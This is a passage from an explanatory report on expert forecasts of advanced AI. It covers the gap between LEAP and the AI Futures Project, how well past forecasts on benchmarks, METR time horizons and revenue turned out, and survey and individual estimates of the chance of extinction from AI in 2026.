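Differences in definition explain some of the gap between LEAP and the AI Futures Project, even though TED-AI is the more demanding standard. LEAP's AGI must be on sale and recognised by most panellists, and the forecast has to allow for wars, regulation and deliberate slowdowns. Even on the generous assumption that these conditions add ten years, removing them would raise the panel's implied chance to only about 20% by 2029, still well below the 35 to 65% that Lifland and colleagues give TED-AI before 2028.

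Definitions matter more in the arguments of November 2026, where "timelines" can mean several things. Mowshowitz lists six, from the development of AI with a particular ability to the death of every human being.

Self-selection probably explains more. People join the AI Futures Project, or write essays about superintelligence, partly because they already think it may come soon. Reporters then select again, since someone who read METR's report and still expects AGI in 2050 isn't news. Respondents to a survey from the 2026 Summit on Existential Security, a gathering of leaders and thinkers in AI safety, were also selected twice. Participants were already concerned about catastrophic risk, and the public data, collected in February, cover only the 59 who agreed to share their answers. LEAP's members are selected too, but its organisers chose them from several professions, and they answer whether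 or not their views have changed.

It is therefore unknown how many experts changed their expectations in the autumn. If LEAP repeated its AGI question, the answers would show whether the change extended beyond the people who write about it.

Insiders tend to favour the explanation that they have better access to evidence. METR's researchers spent three months inside Anthropic, and the company redacted most of the evidence they found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check the estimate. However, *Introducing LEAP* reports no systematic difference between the professions on its panel. If access were decisive, the industry members, some of whom see new models early, should have expected faster progress than the economists and policy specialists. Of 408 comparisons between pairs of groups, 32 were statistically significant, when chance alone would produce about 20. The excess is hard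 to interpret because the same people appear in many of the comparisons. The panel is also a weak test of access, since only 20 of the 76 industry members worked at the five leading companies, and the answers date from 2025.

The dates from spring 2026 are stronger evidence against it. Kokotajlo and colleagues forecast an Automated Coder for mid-2028, based largely on METR's published time horizons, and LEAP's experts made forecasts about the same measurements a few weeks later. An Automated Coder is a lesser achievement than AGI, but Kokotajlo's group expected the rest to follow within a few years, while LEAP's median was two decades away. Erdil works at a leading laboratory and expects full automation much later than Kokotajlo, who does not work at one. In their conversation, Erdil attributed the disagreement to a single idea, that AI could keep making itself much better at research with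 a fixed amount of computing power. He said the evidence so far was not enough to give that idea high credence.

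## How accurate have expert forecasts been?

Checking how earlier forecasts turned out is one way to choose between forecasters who disagree as widely as Kokotajlo and Erdil. The main forecasts for HLMI can't be checked yet, because their 50% dates are decades away, but many forecasts about test scores, mathematics, prices and company revenues can be. Most of the checkable forecasts made since 2022 underestimated AI progress, though there are clear exceptions.

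A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, squares the gap between the forecast probability and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster who gave 80% to an event that then happened scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, while one who gave 30% scores 0.49. Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25. A single event is weak evidence of a forecaster's accuracy, because a forecaster who gives 10% to each of ten unrelated events should expect one of them to happen.

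### Milestones in the AI Impacts surveys

ESPAI's milestone forecasts are hard to score because respondents predicted when a task would become feasible, not when anyone would do it. A public demonstration shows that the task was feasible by then, and perhaps well before. The lack of one is only weak evidence that the task was infeasible, since nobody may have tried. Forecasts that were too late are therefore easier to detect than forecasts that were too early.

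The largest miss so far is in mathematics. In 2023, respondents estimated when AI could solve one of a list of long-standing unsolved problems, such as the Millennium Prize Problems, "without more input from humans". The milestones in Grace and colleagues' chart of the forecasts appear to be in date order, and this one comes after HLMI, so its 50% date was 2047 or later.

On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), the proof consists of about 17 million lines of code for Lean, a program that checks each logical step. Two organisations that develop Lean and its mathematical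 library endorsed the proof the next day.

Strictly, this does not meet ESPAI's milestone, because Alpöge gave the model a good deal of input. By his own account, he began with a simpler setting and then steered the work towards one where he thought two ideas could be combined. Claude made an essential suggestion near the end. But the milestone requires only that a laboratory could, within a year, build a system that works alone, and the system can choose any problem from a long list. Even if reaching the milestone takes several more years, the forecast will have been too late by well over a decade.

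Early forecasts of when AI would match the best entrants in the Putnam competition, a mathematics contest for university students, were also far too late. The 2019 survey by Zhang and colleagues gave a date 29 years earlier than the 2016 ESPAI had. Since the 2019 survey can't have given a date before 2019, the 2016 date must have been 2048 or later. By 2023 the forecast had moved to within ten years. In July 2025, AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. The two contests differ, but after that result it would be surprising if no laboratory could build a system to match the best Putnam entrants.

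Respondents in 2023 expected AI to reach a third milestone, fine-tuning an open language model without help, by 2028. The best evidence comes from RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning problems that includes fine-tuning an older model, GPT-2. A score of 1 means matching the performance of human experts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that the best score at the end of 2025 was 1.13, though that model attempted only five of the seven problems.

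| Survey | Milestone | Forecast | Outcome by December 2026 | Source for the outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Match the best Putnam entrants | 50% by 2048 or later | Very probably feasible; Olympiad gold in July 2025 | Forecasting Research Institute |
| 2016 | HLMI | 10% by 2025 | Not reached | Hong, discussed below |
| 2023 | Fine-tune a language model unaided | 50% by 2028 | Probably feasible by the end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
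| 2023 | Solve a long-standing mathematical problem unaided | 50% by 2047 or later | Done with human guidance in November 2026 | MoveTheNeedle.news |

ESPAI's respondents also seem to have been too optimistic at times. Of 18 tasks that Grace and colleagues compare across the surveys, 15 had later predicted dates in the newer surveys than in 2016, and the dates for truck drivers, retail salespeople and surgeons also moved later. Respondents in 2022 and 2023 evidently thought that their predecessors' dates were too early. However, this is a change of opinion rather than a measured outcome, and in the 2019 survey the dates for most tasks had moved earlier.

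### LEAP's forecast for a Millennium Prize Problem

In 2025, LEAP's experts estimated how likely AI was to solve a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. A quarter of them gave 81% or more, and a quarter gave 30% or less. Whether the Riemann proof counts depends on how much of the work AI must do. If substantial help is enough, the event happened 14 years before the deadline. If AI must find a proof without a mathematician's guidance, the forecast is still unresolved. *AI may have helped solve the most famous problem in maths* (Yates, 2026) quotes Alpöge as saying that he found the proof "working with Claude", which describes a collaboration.

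If the proof counts, an expert who gave 81% has a Brier score of 0.04 and one who gave 30% has a score of 0.49. But the proof came little more than a year after the forecasts, probably sooner than even the optimists expected. An 81% chance over 15 years, spread evenly, is about 10% a year, and a 30% chance is about 2% a year. An expert who expected AI to improve steadily would have put even less of the probability in the first year.

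### The 2022 tournament

The most systematic record of accuracy comes from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), in which 169 experts and superforecasters exchanged arguments and made forecasts about threats to humanity. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that now have answers. Four of these questions were about AI's results on tests: MATH (competition problems), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on many academic subjects), QuALITY (reading long passages) and the Mathematical Olympiad.

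| What happened | Probability from superforecasters | Probability from domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

Experts and superforecasters both underestimated AI on all four tests, and superforecasters did so by more. For the Olympiad, superforecasters had a Brier score of 0.95 and experts had 0.84 (lower is better). The four results together would be about 65 times as likely under the experts' probabilities as under the superforecasters' if the results were independent, which they are not, because general language models improved quickly and raised scores on several tests at once. It is fairer to count the four results as one or two surprises.

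Superforecasters and experts were almost equally accurate across all the resolved questions. The experts did better on AI, but the questions also covered other subjects, such as nuclear weapons and renewable energy. Both groups overestimated progress in climate technology. The median superforecaster predicted that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the median expert predicted 0.60 million. The actual amount was 0.01 million. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram, while superforecasters had predicted $4.50 and experts $3.50. The experts overestimated progress by more than the superforecasters on both questions, so people who follow a technology closely do not always underestimate it.

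Individual participants easily beat a sample of educated members of the public, but they did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. Taking the median of all the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but the median still did not clearly beat extending the trend.

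### Forecasts for 2025

At the end of 2024 and the start of 2025, 421 people forecast how AI would progress during 2025 in a survey by AI Digest, an organisation that explains AI developments. Epoch AI reviewed the results with AI Digest and the AI Futures Project. Most respondents had some professional or academic experience of AI, usually five years or less. Respondents also expected HLMI unusually early, half of them by 2030.

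| Question | Value in the survey | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning problems) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (repairing Python software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (everyday computer tasks) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
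| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

Epoch AI judges that the forecasters predicted the test scores well, except on Cybench, where their forecasts were too low. Some of this success is less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open. That model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24% and the best SWE-Bench score to about 72%. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, 275 of the 413 ranked forecasters made their predictions after the announcement, so for them 40% on FrontierMath was a step up from 24% rather than from 2%.

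Survey respondents underestimated the companies' revenue by almost half. Part of the error came from the survey's starting figure, which was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, but tripling the correct starting figure of $6.4 billion gives about $19 billion, and the companies reached $30.4 billion. Respondents also gave only a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise, from medium to high, its rating of the danger that its models could help people make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. OpenAI did raise it. Respondents overestimated how much the American public would worry about technology.

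Respondents who expected HLMI after 2030 scored slightly higher than those who expected it by 2030, but the difference was not statistically significant. People who expected HLMI early tended to predict higher scores on the tests, which sometimes made their predictions too high. Three members of the AI Futures Project who shared their names finished 10th, 16th and 41st, a good result for a group with some of the earliest dates for human-level AI. But each of them did worst on a question where they had predicted too much progress. Lifland, who decided how to score the survey, stayed anonymous on the public ranking.

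### METR's time horizon

LEAP's April 2026 forecasts about METR's time horizon were short-term too, and events have already overtaken them. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it calculates the figure. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of software tasks and records how long they take, then fits a curve to each AI model's successes and failures. The curve has the form

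P(t) = 1 / [1 + (t/h)ᵇ]

where P(t) is the chance that the model completes a task that takes a person time t, h is the task length at which that chance is 50%, and b is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/b), which is always shorter than h. For GPT-5, METR's first estimate of the 50% horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes and its first estimate of the 80% horizon was only 25 minutes.

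LEAP's median expert predicted that the longest 80% horizon at the end of 2026 would be 3.4 hours. The median superforecaster predicted 3.5 hours, and the public predicted 3 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on 8 May, before the survey closed and with almost eight months of the year left.

METR's next large update, released on 20 November, added longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. If the working week is a 50% horizon, as METR's headline figures usually are, and the ratio between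 the 50% and 80% horizons is the same as for GPT-5, the 80% horizon is a little over seven hours. Extending the May figure at the reported doubling rate gives about 11 hours. Both estimates are rough, but each is at least twice the experts' forecast. They also suggest that AI has reached, or nearly reached, the eight-hour horizon that the median expert expected in 2030.

The experts seem to have underestimated how fast the trend was rising. When they began, the best 80% horizon was an hour and a half. If it had doubled every seven months, close to the average rate since 2019, it would have reached about three and a half hours by the end of December, almost exactly what they predicted. But METR (2026) had estimated in January that the horizon had been doubling every 89 days since 2024. At that rate, it would have reached about 11 hours.

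Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR and came third in the survey for 2025, made a similar mistake. In January 2026 she predicted that the best 50% horizon would be 24 hours at the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) writes that by early March a new model had an estimated horizon of 12 hours, and that her forecast already seemed much too low.

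Forecasters have also overestimated this measure. A graph published with *AI 2027* included a curve that reached an 80% horizon of four hours by the end of 2025. In August 2025, tdo (2025) posted in *tdko's Shortform* that GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes, and another reader called the result strong evidence against that curve. The best model had still not reached four hours in May 2026.

METR's figures are uncertain enough to complicate all these comparisons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, finds that the doubling time changes by less than 10% under different assumptions about how long the tasks take people, but that the horizons themselves could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The May result could therefore be anywhere from about 80 minutes to seven hours. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*,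 adds that multiplying a task's length by the same factor doesn't always make it harder by the same amount. Tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours. LEAP's forecasters were predicting METR's published number, so they were still wrong, but these problems limit what the number shows about AI.

### What these results say about dates for HLMI

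Past accuracy helps to choose between two forecasters only where they gave an event different probabilities. By Bayes' rule, the event multiplies the odds in favour of one forecaster by the probability that forecaster gave it, divided by the probability the other gave it. XPT's experts gave an AI winning Olympiad gold in mathematics a probability of 8.6%, and its superforecasters gave it 2.3%. Someone who had trusted both groups equally about AI and mathematics should therefore favour the experts after the gold by 8.6 to 2.3, or about 79% to 21%.

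According to Epoch AI, a crucial difference between Erdil and Lifland is how useful they think test scores are for measuring progress towards HLMI. Both could predict the 2025 scores perfectly and still disagree by decades about when HLMI will arrive. The AI Futures Project notes that its survey's respondents were about right on test scores and gave a median date of 2030 for HLMI, which would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030. But respondents who gave later dates predicted the scores just as accurately, so the same reasoning would support their dates equally well.

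In the XPT, too, participants' accuracy on the resolved questions had almost no correlation with their views on long-term risks, and none of the correlations was statistically significant. Short-term records therefore do not yet give a good reason to prefer one group's long-term forecasts. The study could have missed a link between short-term and long-term skill, because only a few of the 38 questions were about AI and the participants' scores were close together.

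Tests also tend to cover the kind of work where AI improves fastest. Companies can train a model by repeated trial and error when a computer can check each answer, as it can in much of mathematics and programming. That method is harder to use for choosing a research direction. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of METR's new tasks that require judgement. In one, models designed new tests of AI, and METR's staff considered none of the tests useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

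Practical work shows a similar gap. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, and none met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares time horizons extrapolated from METR's measurements with internal figures from OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. The exact ratios may not hold because Naam converts one index of ability into another, but Hong's result does not depend on that conversion.

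The Riemann proof can therefore support two conclusions, because ESPAI's respondents expected HLMI to come before AI could solve such a problem alone. They may have been too pessimistic about AI in general, and HLMI may be much closer than 2047. Or they may have misjudged mathematics in particular, in which case famous proofs are a poor guide to how soon machines will wire houses or run companies. AI's weak results on judgement and office work favour the second explanation for now, but researchers have underestimated AI so often that they should also give the first some weight.

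Forecasts for the distant future change little when an early date passes. The 2016 ESPAI gave a 10% chance of HLMI by 2025 and 50% by 2061. HLMI did not arrive by 2025, which was 90% likely according to the forecast. If the rest of the curve is unchanged, the chance of HLMI by 2061 falls only from 50% to (50 − 10)/(100 − 10) ≈ 44%. Simon's 1960 prediction was much easier to refute because he gave a firm deadline of twenty years.

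The same difference applies to forecasts made in 2026. If no Superhuman AI Researcher exists by the end of 2027, the AI Futures Project's latest forecast will look clearly too early. LEAP's median forecast of 2050 can't be shown to be too early until that year, and before then only the arrival of AGI could be strong evidence against it.

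## How good or bad do experts expect the outcome to be?

Forecasts of whether HLMI will be good for humanity are much harder to check than forecasts of when it will arrive, because they concern the long run and no one would survive to confirm a prediction of extinction. Surveys can still show how opinion is spread. In the 2023 ESPAI, AI Impacts asked respondents to assume that HLMI will eventually exist and to divide 100% between five possible long-run effects on humanity. These ranged from extremely good, such as rapid growth in human flourishing, to extremely bad, such as human extinction.

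Of the 2,704 people who answered, 68% thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones. Among these optimists, 48% still gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance, and 59% of pessimists gave an extremely good outcome at least a 5% chance.

Grace and colleagues found that 58% of all respondents gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 5% chance. About 33% of all respondents (0.68 × 0.48) were optimists who did so. More than half of those who saw a substantial chance of disaster therefore also thought things would probably go well, so AI researchers don't divide neatly into hopeful and fearful camps. O'Donovan and colleagues describe a similar result from Luye Bao and colleagues' separate survey of 2,352 AI scientists. The largest group, 41%, saw both high risks and high benefits in AI, compared with 21% of the public.

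Experts' views about outcomes have not changed in line with their forecasts of dates. Between 2022 and 2023, the forecast date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier, but the mean probability of an extremely bad outcome fell from 14% to 9%. The median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. The median probability of an extremely good outcome fell from 20% in 2016 to 10% in 2022 and was still 10% in 2023.

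Respondents agreed more about what to do. In 2023, 70% wanted society to give AI safety research a higher priority, up from 49% in 2016. But they were split on how fast AI should progress over the next five years. Asked which pace would make them most optimistic about humanity's future, 35% chose slower progress, 39% chose faster, and 27% chose the current speed. More than half also thought that people's concerns about future risks from AI were due largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research. A researcher can hold that view and still give disaster a 5% chance, because they may have other reasons for concern.

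### Four questions about disaster

An extremely bad outcome need not mean extinction, so AI Impacts also asked each respondent one of three more specific questions about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed in the cause given and in whether there was a time limit.

| What respondents estimated | Answers in 2023 | Share giving at least 10% | Median |
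|---|---|---|---|
| Extremely bad long-run effect of HLMI, as one of five outcomes | 2,704 | 38% | 5% |
| Future AI advances cause extinction or disempowerment | 1,321 | 47% | 5% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 655 | 41% | 5% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causes extinction or disempowerment | 661 | 51% | 10% |

The time limit lowered the answers, as it should, because the risk of a disaster within a century is only part of the total risk. Oddly, the median probability given for extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction caused by AI in any way. Loss of control is only one of the ways AI could cause extinction (others include its use in a war or by terrorists), so its probability can't be higher than the total. Perhaps naming a mechanism made the disaster easier to imagine.

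However, the doubling of the median exaggerates the difference. Most people answer such questions in round numbers, so a median can jump from 5% to 10% when only a few respondents change their answers. The share giving at least 10% rose only from 47% to 51%, which could be due to chance with samples of this size. Still, the answers should logically have been lower, and the comparison shows no sign of that.

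The gap between the first two rows is harder to dismiss. An extremely bad outcome is the broader category, and respondents to that question had to assume that HLMI will exist, so their estimates should have been higher. They were lower, with a mean of 9% against 16.2% for the question about AI advances. The question format may explain this. Someone with no idea might type 50% when asked about a single event, but 20% for each of five outcomes that must add up to 100%. Some respondents may also have thought that people could permanently lose power to machines and still live well, which would count as disempowerment but not as an extremely bad outcome.

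Depending on which of four questions they received, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to something as bad as extinction. AI Impacts asked for percentages in all four, so the similar results do not rule out the possibility, raised by the experiment with "1 in X" answers, that a different format would have produced much smaller numbers.

### A median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%

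The question about future AI advances has a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2%, and both are correct summaries of the same answers. Suppose that ten researchers reply as follows:

0%, 1%, 1%, 5%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20%, 35%, 80%

The fifth and sixth answers are both 5%, so the median is 5%. The answers add up to 162, so the mean is 16.2%. The two most worried researchers account for 115 of those 162 points. If the most worried researcher had said 20% instead of 80%, the mean would have fallen to 10.2% and the median would have stayed at 5%.

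Very low answers can't balance the high ones, because a probability can't go below zero. A researcher who is certain that AI will not cause extinction is only five points below the median, while one who is certain that it will is 95 points above. The mean also barely depends on how sceptical the sceptics are. If one of the researchers who answered 1% had meant one in a million, the mean would have fallen by only a tenth of a percentage point.

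A newspaper that wants to describe the typical researcher should report the median. It would be wrong to say that the average researcher sees a 16% chance of extinction, and in the invented group nobody gave an answer between 10% and 20%. The mean is more useful for someone deciding how much to spend on reducing the risk, because it takes account of extreme views. But it also gives a lot of weight to high numbers typed carelessly.

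Other groups have given higher and lower figures. Müller and Bostrom's respondents gave an extremely bad outcome an average probability of 18%, and safety specialists at the 2026 Summit on Existential Security gave extinction or permanent disempowerment by 2100 a median probability of 25%. In XPT, the median probability of AI causing extinction by 2100 was 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. In the 2019 survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues, whose respondents had published at NeurIPS or ICML, the median probability of an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

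### Asking about worries instead of probabilities

O'Donovan and colleagues at University College London (UCL) think questions of this kind are the wrong way to find out what researchers believe. For their own survey, they collected the names of 165,226 people who had written papers in four areas of AI research since 2020, and emailed 99,516 of them in June 2024, offering no payment. The final data include answers from 4,260 people, 77% of whom worked in universities or research organisations.

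The survey's reported response rate is 7.6%, almost twice the 4% that Katja Grace attributes to it. The higher figure includes all 7,595 people who started the questionnaire. The analysis used answers from 4,260 people, or 4.3% of those invited, which is probably where the 4% figure comes from.

The UCL team asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They read the 3,718 answers and sorted them into 51 categories, placing some answers in two or three. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Existential risk came 16th, with 3.4%, behind hype, bias and privacy.

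The low figure depends partly on how finely the team divided the answers. It had separate categories for alignment and control, meaning the problem of making AI do what people want (4.0%); advanced AI (2.0%); unspecified fears about safety (1.6%); and disempowerment (1.0%). The team counted an answer that began "AGI is approaching but we are not ready" under safety. All five categories together make up a small minority, at most 12% and probably less, because some answers fell into more than one.

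Critics argue that ESPAI treats AI researchers as having special knowledge of the future, when their expertise is in building and studying AI. They also object that the survey's designers decide in advance which danger matters, since respondents asked about human extinction have to answer in percentages even if they find the idea absurd or would rather discuss surveillance. O'Donovan and colleagues add that AI Impacts focuses on existential risk, and conclude that its questions reveal very little about researchers' diversity or uncertainty.

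When ESPAI asked for probabilities, 64% of respondents gave some chance to both extremely good and extremely bad outcomes. An open question can't detect that kind of uncertainty, because each person names only one worry.

Asking people for their greatest worry also doesn't measure how likely they think it is. A researcher could think that AI has a 5% chance of causing extinction but name misinformation as their greatest worry, because it is already happening and they may feel able to do something about it. Another who puts the chance of extinction at one in a thousand might still name it as their greatest worry because so much is at stake. The UCL figure of 3.4% and ESPAI's median of 5% could therefore both be accurate for the same group of people.

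AI Impacts also asked about worries, and the two surveys largely agree on them. In 2023, 1,345 ESPAI respondents rated how much concern 11 scenarios deserve over the next 30 years. The spread of false information ranked first, with 86% saying it deserves substantial or extreme concern, followed by manipulation of public opinion at 79%. The figure was 73% both for dangerous groups using AI to make powerful tools, such as engineered viruses, and for authoritarian rulers using AI to control their populations. Scenarios in which AI has the wrong goals ranked lower, but more than 30% thought each of the 11 scenarios deserved at least substantial concern.

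The UCL result suggests that many researchers don't hold their estimates of extinction firmly. If most of them had arrived at 5% on their own and taken it seriously, more than a few per cent would probably have mentioned extinction when asked what worried them most. Many probably worked out a number only when asked for one, as with the dates. ESPAI is good evidence that most AI researchers won't rule out a catastrophe, but weaker evidence that they think about it much.

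Half of the UCL respondents agreed that AGI is inevitable. Of these, 5% named existential risk or alignment, compared with 1% of those who disagreed. Of all respondents, 87% thought that AI's benefits outweigh or balance its risks, compared with 57% of the British public in an earlier official survey. The UCL answers date from the summer of 2024, so they do not show what researchers thought after the events of 2026.

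### The next 20 years

In April and May 2026 the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP's panellists about AI's overall effect on the United States over the next 20 years. It found that 57.5% of experts, 69.8% of superforecasters and 42.0% of the public predicted a somewhat or very positive effect. Some of the other 42.5% of experts may have expected little effect or a mixture of good and bad, rather than harm.

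More experts than members of the public expected AI to improve particular abilities. About 73% of experts thought it would make people better at solving problems, compared with 49% of the public, and 58% thought it would make them better at difficult decisions, compared with 37% of the public. Similar shares of both groups, 68% of experts and 67% of the public, expected people to become worse at forming meaningful relationships.

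These answers are weak evidence of how experts expect HLMI or superintelligence to turn out. The period ends in 2046, and the panel's median year for AGI was 2050, so many of the experts were probably judging AI that still falls short of human ability. An expert who expects good effects over those 20 years could still fear what comes afterwards.

### Individual estimates in autumn 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned as a researcher at Anthropic and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), his post drew more than 110 million views, and many people first learned that AI researchers routinely estimate the chance of human extinction. Researchers call this number p(doom). Some use it to mean literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or humanity's loss of control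 over society (Axios, *Here's how AI could kill us all*, 2026).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, supported Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Fortune (2026) also quotes Samuel Marks, another team leader there, who wrote in a personal capacity that among AI developers "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". But ESPAI found that seniority had little effect on the probability published researchers gave to extremely bad outcomes. The difference may arise because senior staff at AI companies know more about unreleased systems, or because people who were already worried founded the companies.

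Later that month Neel Nanda, a research scientist at Google DeepMind, said in a video that there was at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, and called that "ridiculously high". Palisade Research, an AI safety nonprofit, had collected statements in which current and former employees of AI companies said that their fears were sincere and not marketing, according to a Reuters report carried by The Jerusalem Post, *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*.

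In October, Geoffrey Irving gave a much higher estimate in *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, putting the chance that "we all die" because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50% (Irving, 2026). Irving is chief scientist at the nonprofit Resolution, previously held the same role at the UK AI Security Institute, and has worked at OpenAI and DeepMind. He did not claim the figure was precise. It reflects his view that several fundamental debates about AI are unresolved and will stay that way until it is too late to change course. Resolving one of them could change the estimate substantially, but Irving argues that people have to act before then, and he wants AI development to pause now.

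In September Paul Christiano warned of a "meaningful risk" of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term" (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He put this risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three. In 2023 he had told a podcast that there was perhaps a 10 to 20% chance of an AI takeover in which most humans die (Fortune, 2023). That earlier estimate had no deadline, whereas the 15% covers only three years and includes a loss of control that most people survive.

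| Person | Event | Period | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Irving | Everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI | None stated | About 50% |
| Dario Amodei | Things go "really, really badly" | None stated | 25% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | AI causes human extinction | Three decades | 10–20% |
| Paul Christiano | Catastrophic and irreversible loss of control | Three years | 15% |
| Evan Hubinger | AI kills all humans | Ten years | Over 10% |
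| Neel Nanda | AI leads to human extinction | None stated | At least 10% |
| Yann LeCun | AI causes human extinction | None stated | Under 0.01% |

Hinton's, Amodei's and LeCun's estimates all date from before the autumn. LeCun has as strong a claim to expertise as anyone in the table. He shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest honour, with Hinton and Yoshua Bengio for their work on the methods behind modern AI. JLW Newsletter (2026), an anonymous publication and a weak source for an exact figure, gives Bengio's estimate as about 20% and reports that LeCun considers extinction by AI less likely than an asteroid wiping out humanity. If those figures are roughly right, Bengio's estimate is at least 2,000 times as high as LeCun's.

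Few sceptics give a number. *Does AI pose an existential risk?* (Snoswell, Shafiabady and colleagues, 2025) contains yes-or-no answers from five contributors, three of whom said no. These answers can't be compared directly with probabilities. Of two people who both put the chance of extinction at 1%, one might reasonably say no, while the other might say yes because no engineer would accept a 1% chance of a bridge collapsing.

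Some critics from outside AI research reject the whole discussion. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, the science writer Philip Ball calls the idea that AI could destroy humanity a story that the AI industry has imposed. The companies do have an interest in making their products seem powerful, and Hubinger's post appeared weeks before Anthropic was due to sell shares to the public. The charge fits Irving less well, because he has left the companies and wants them to stop. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), the psychologist Steven Pinker separates the ordinary work of making AI safe from predictions of doom.

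Self-selection affects these statements as it does the forecasts of dates, so we can't tell from the statements how common each view is. Palisade, for example, gathered testimony from people who wanted to warn the public. Some people close to the subject remain undecided. The mathematician Timothy Gowers agreed to advise a new institute for AI safety because he did not know how worried he ought to be. Gowers (2026) points out in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* that lowering the probability of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives on average. This holds whether the total risk is 5% or 50%, but not if LeCun is right that it is below 0.01%, because a risk that small can't fall by 0.1 percentage points.

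## Why do informed people still disagree after hearing each other's arguments?

Irving's estimate of the chance that AI kills everyone is at least 5,000 times as high as LeCun's. Both have worked on AI for years, so neither is likely to have missed the other side's main arguments. The Forecasting Research Institute has run two studies in which people with opposing views spent weeks or months trying to persuade each other, and in both their views ended almost as far apart as they began.

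### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

XPT ran from June to October 2022 and brought together 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, nuclear weapons, biological threats and other dangers. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, explains the design in *#200* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast. The organisers spent about six months writing definitions, so that any disagreements would be about the same events. "Extinction", for example, included any fall in the world's population to below 5,000.

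Participants first made forecasts in private. Experts and superforecasters then worked in separate teams. In the third stage the organisers combined these into mixed teams, and in the fourth each team saw the other teams' forecasts. Participants could revise their forecasts at every stage and had to explain them in writing. The explanations and discussions came to more than five million words.

Forecasts about 2100 could not be checked in 2022, so the organisers could not pay people for accuracy. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, they instead offered bonuses to people who wrote persuasive explanations and accurately predicted other participants' forecasts. Teammates voted on whose comments were most useful. These payments rewarded people for understanding the other side, although someone can predict opinions well without knowing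 anything about 2100.

The table gives the median forecasts at the end. For AI and nuclear war, the experts are specialists in that subject.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
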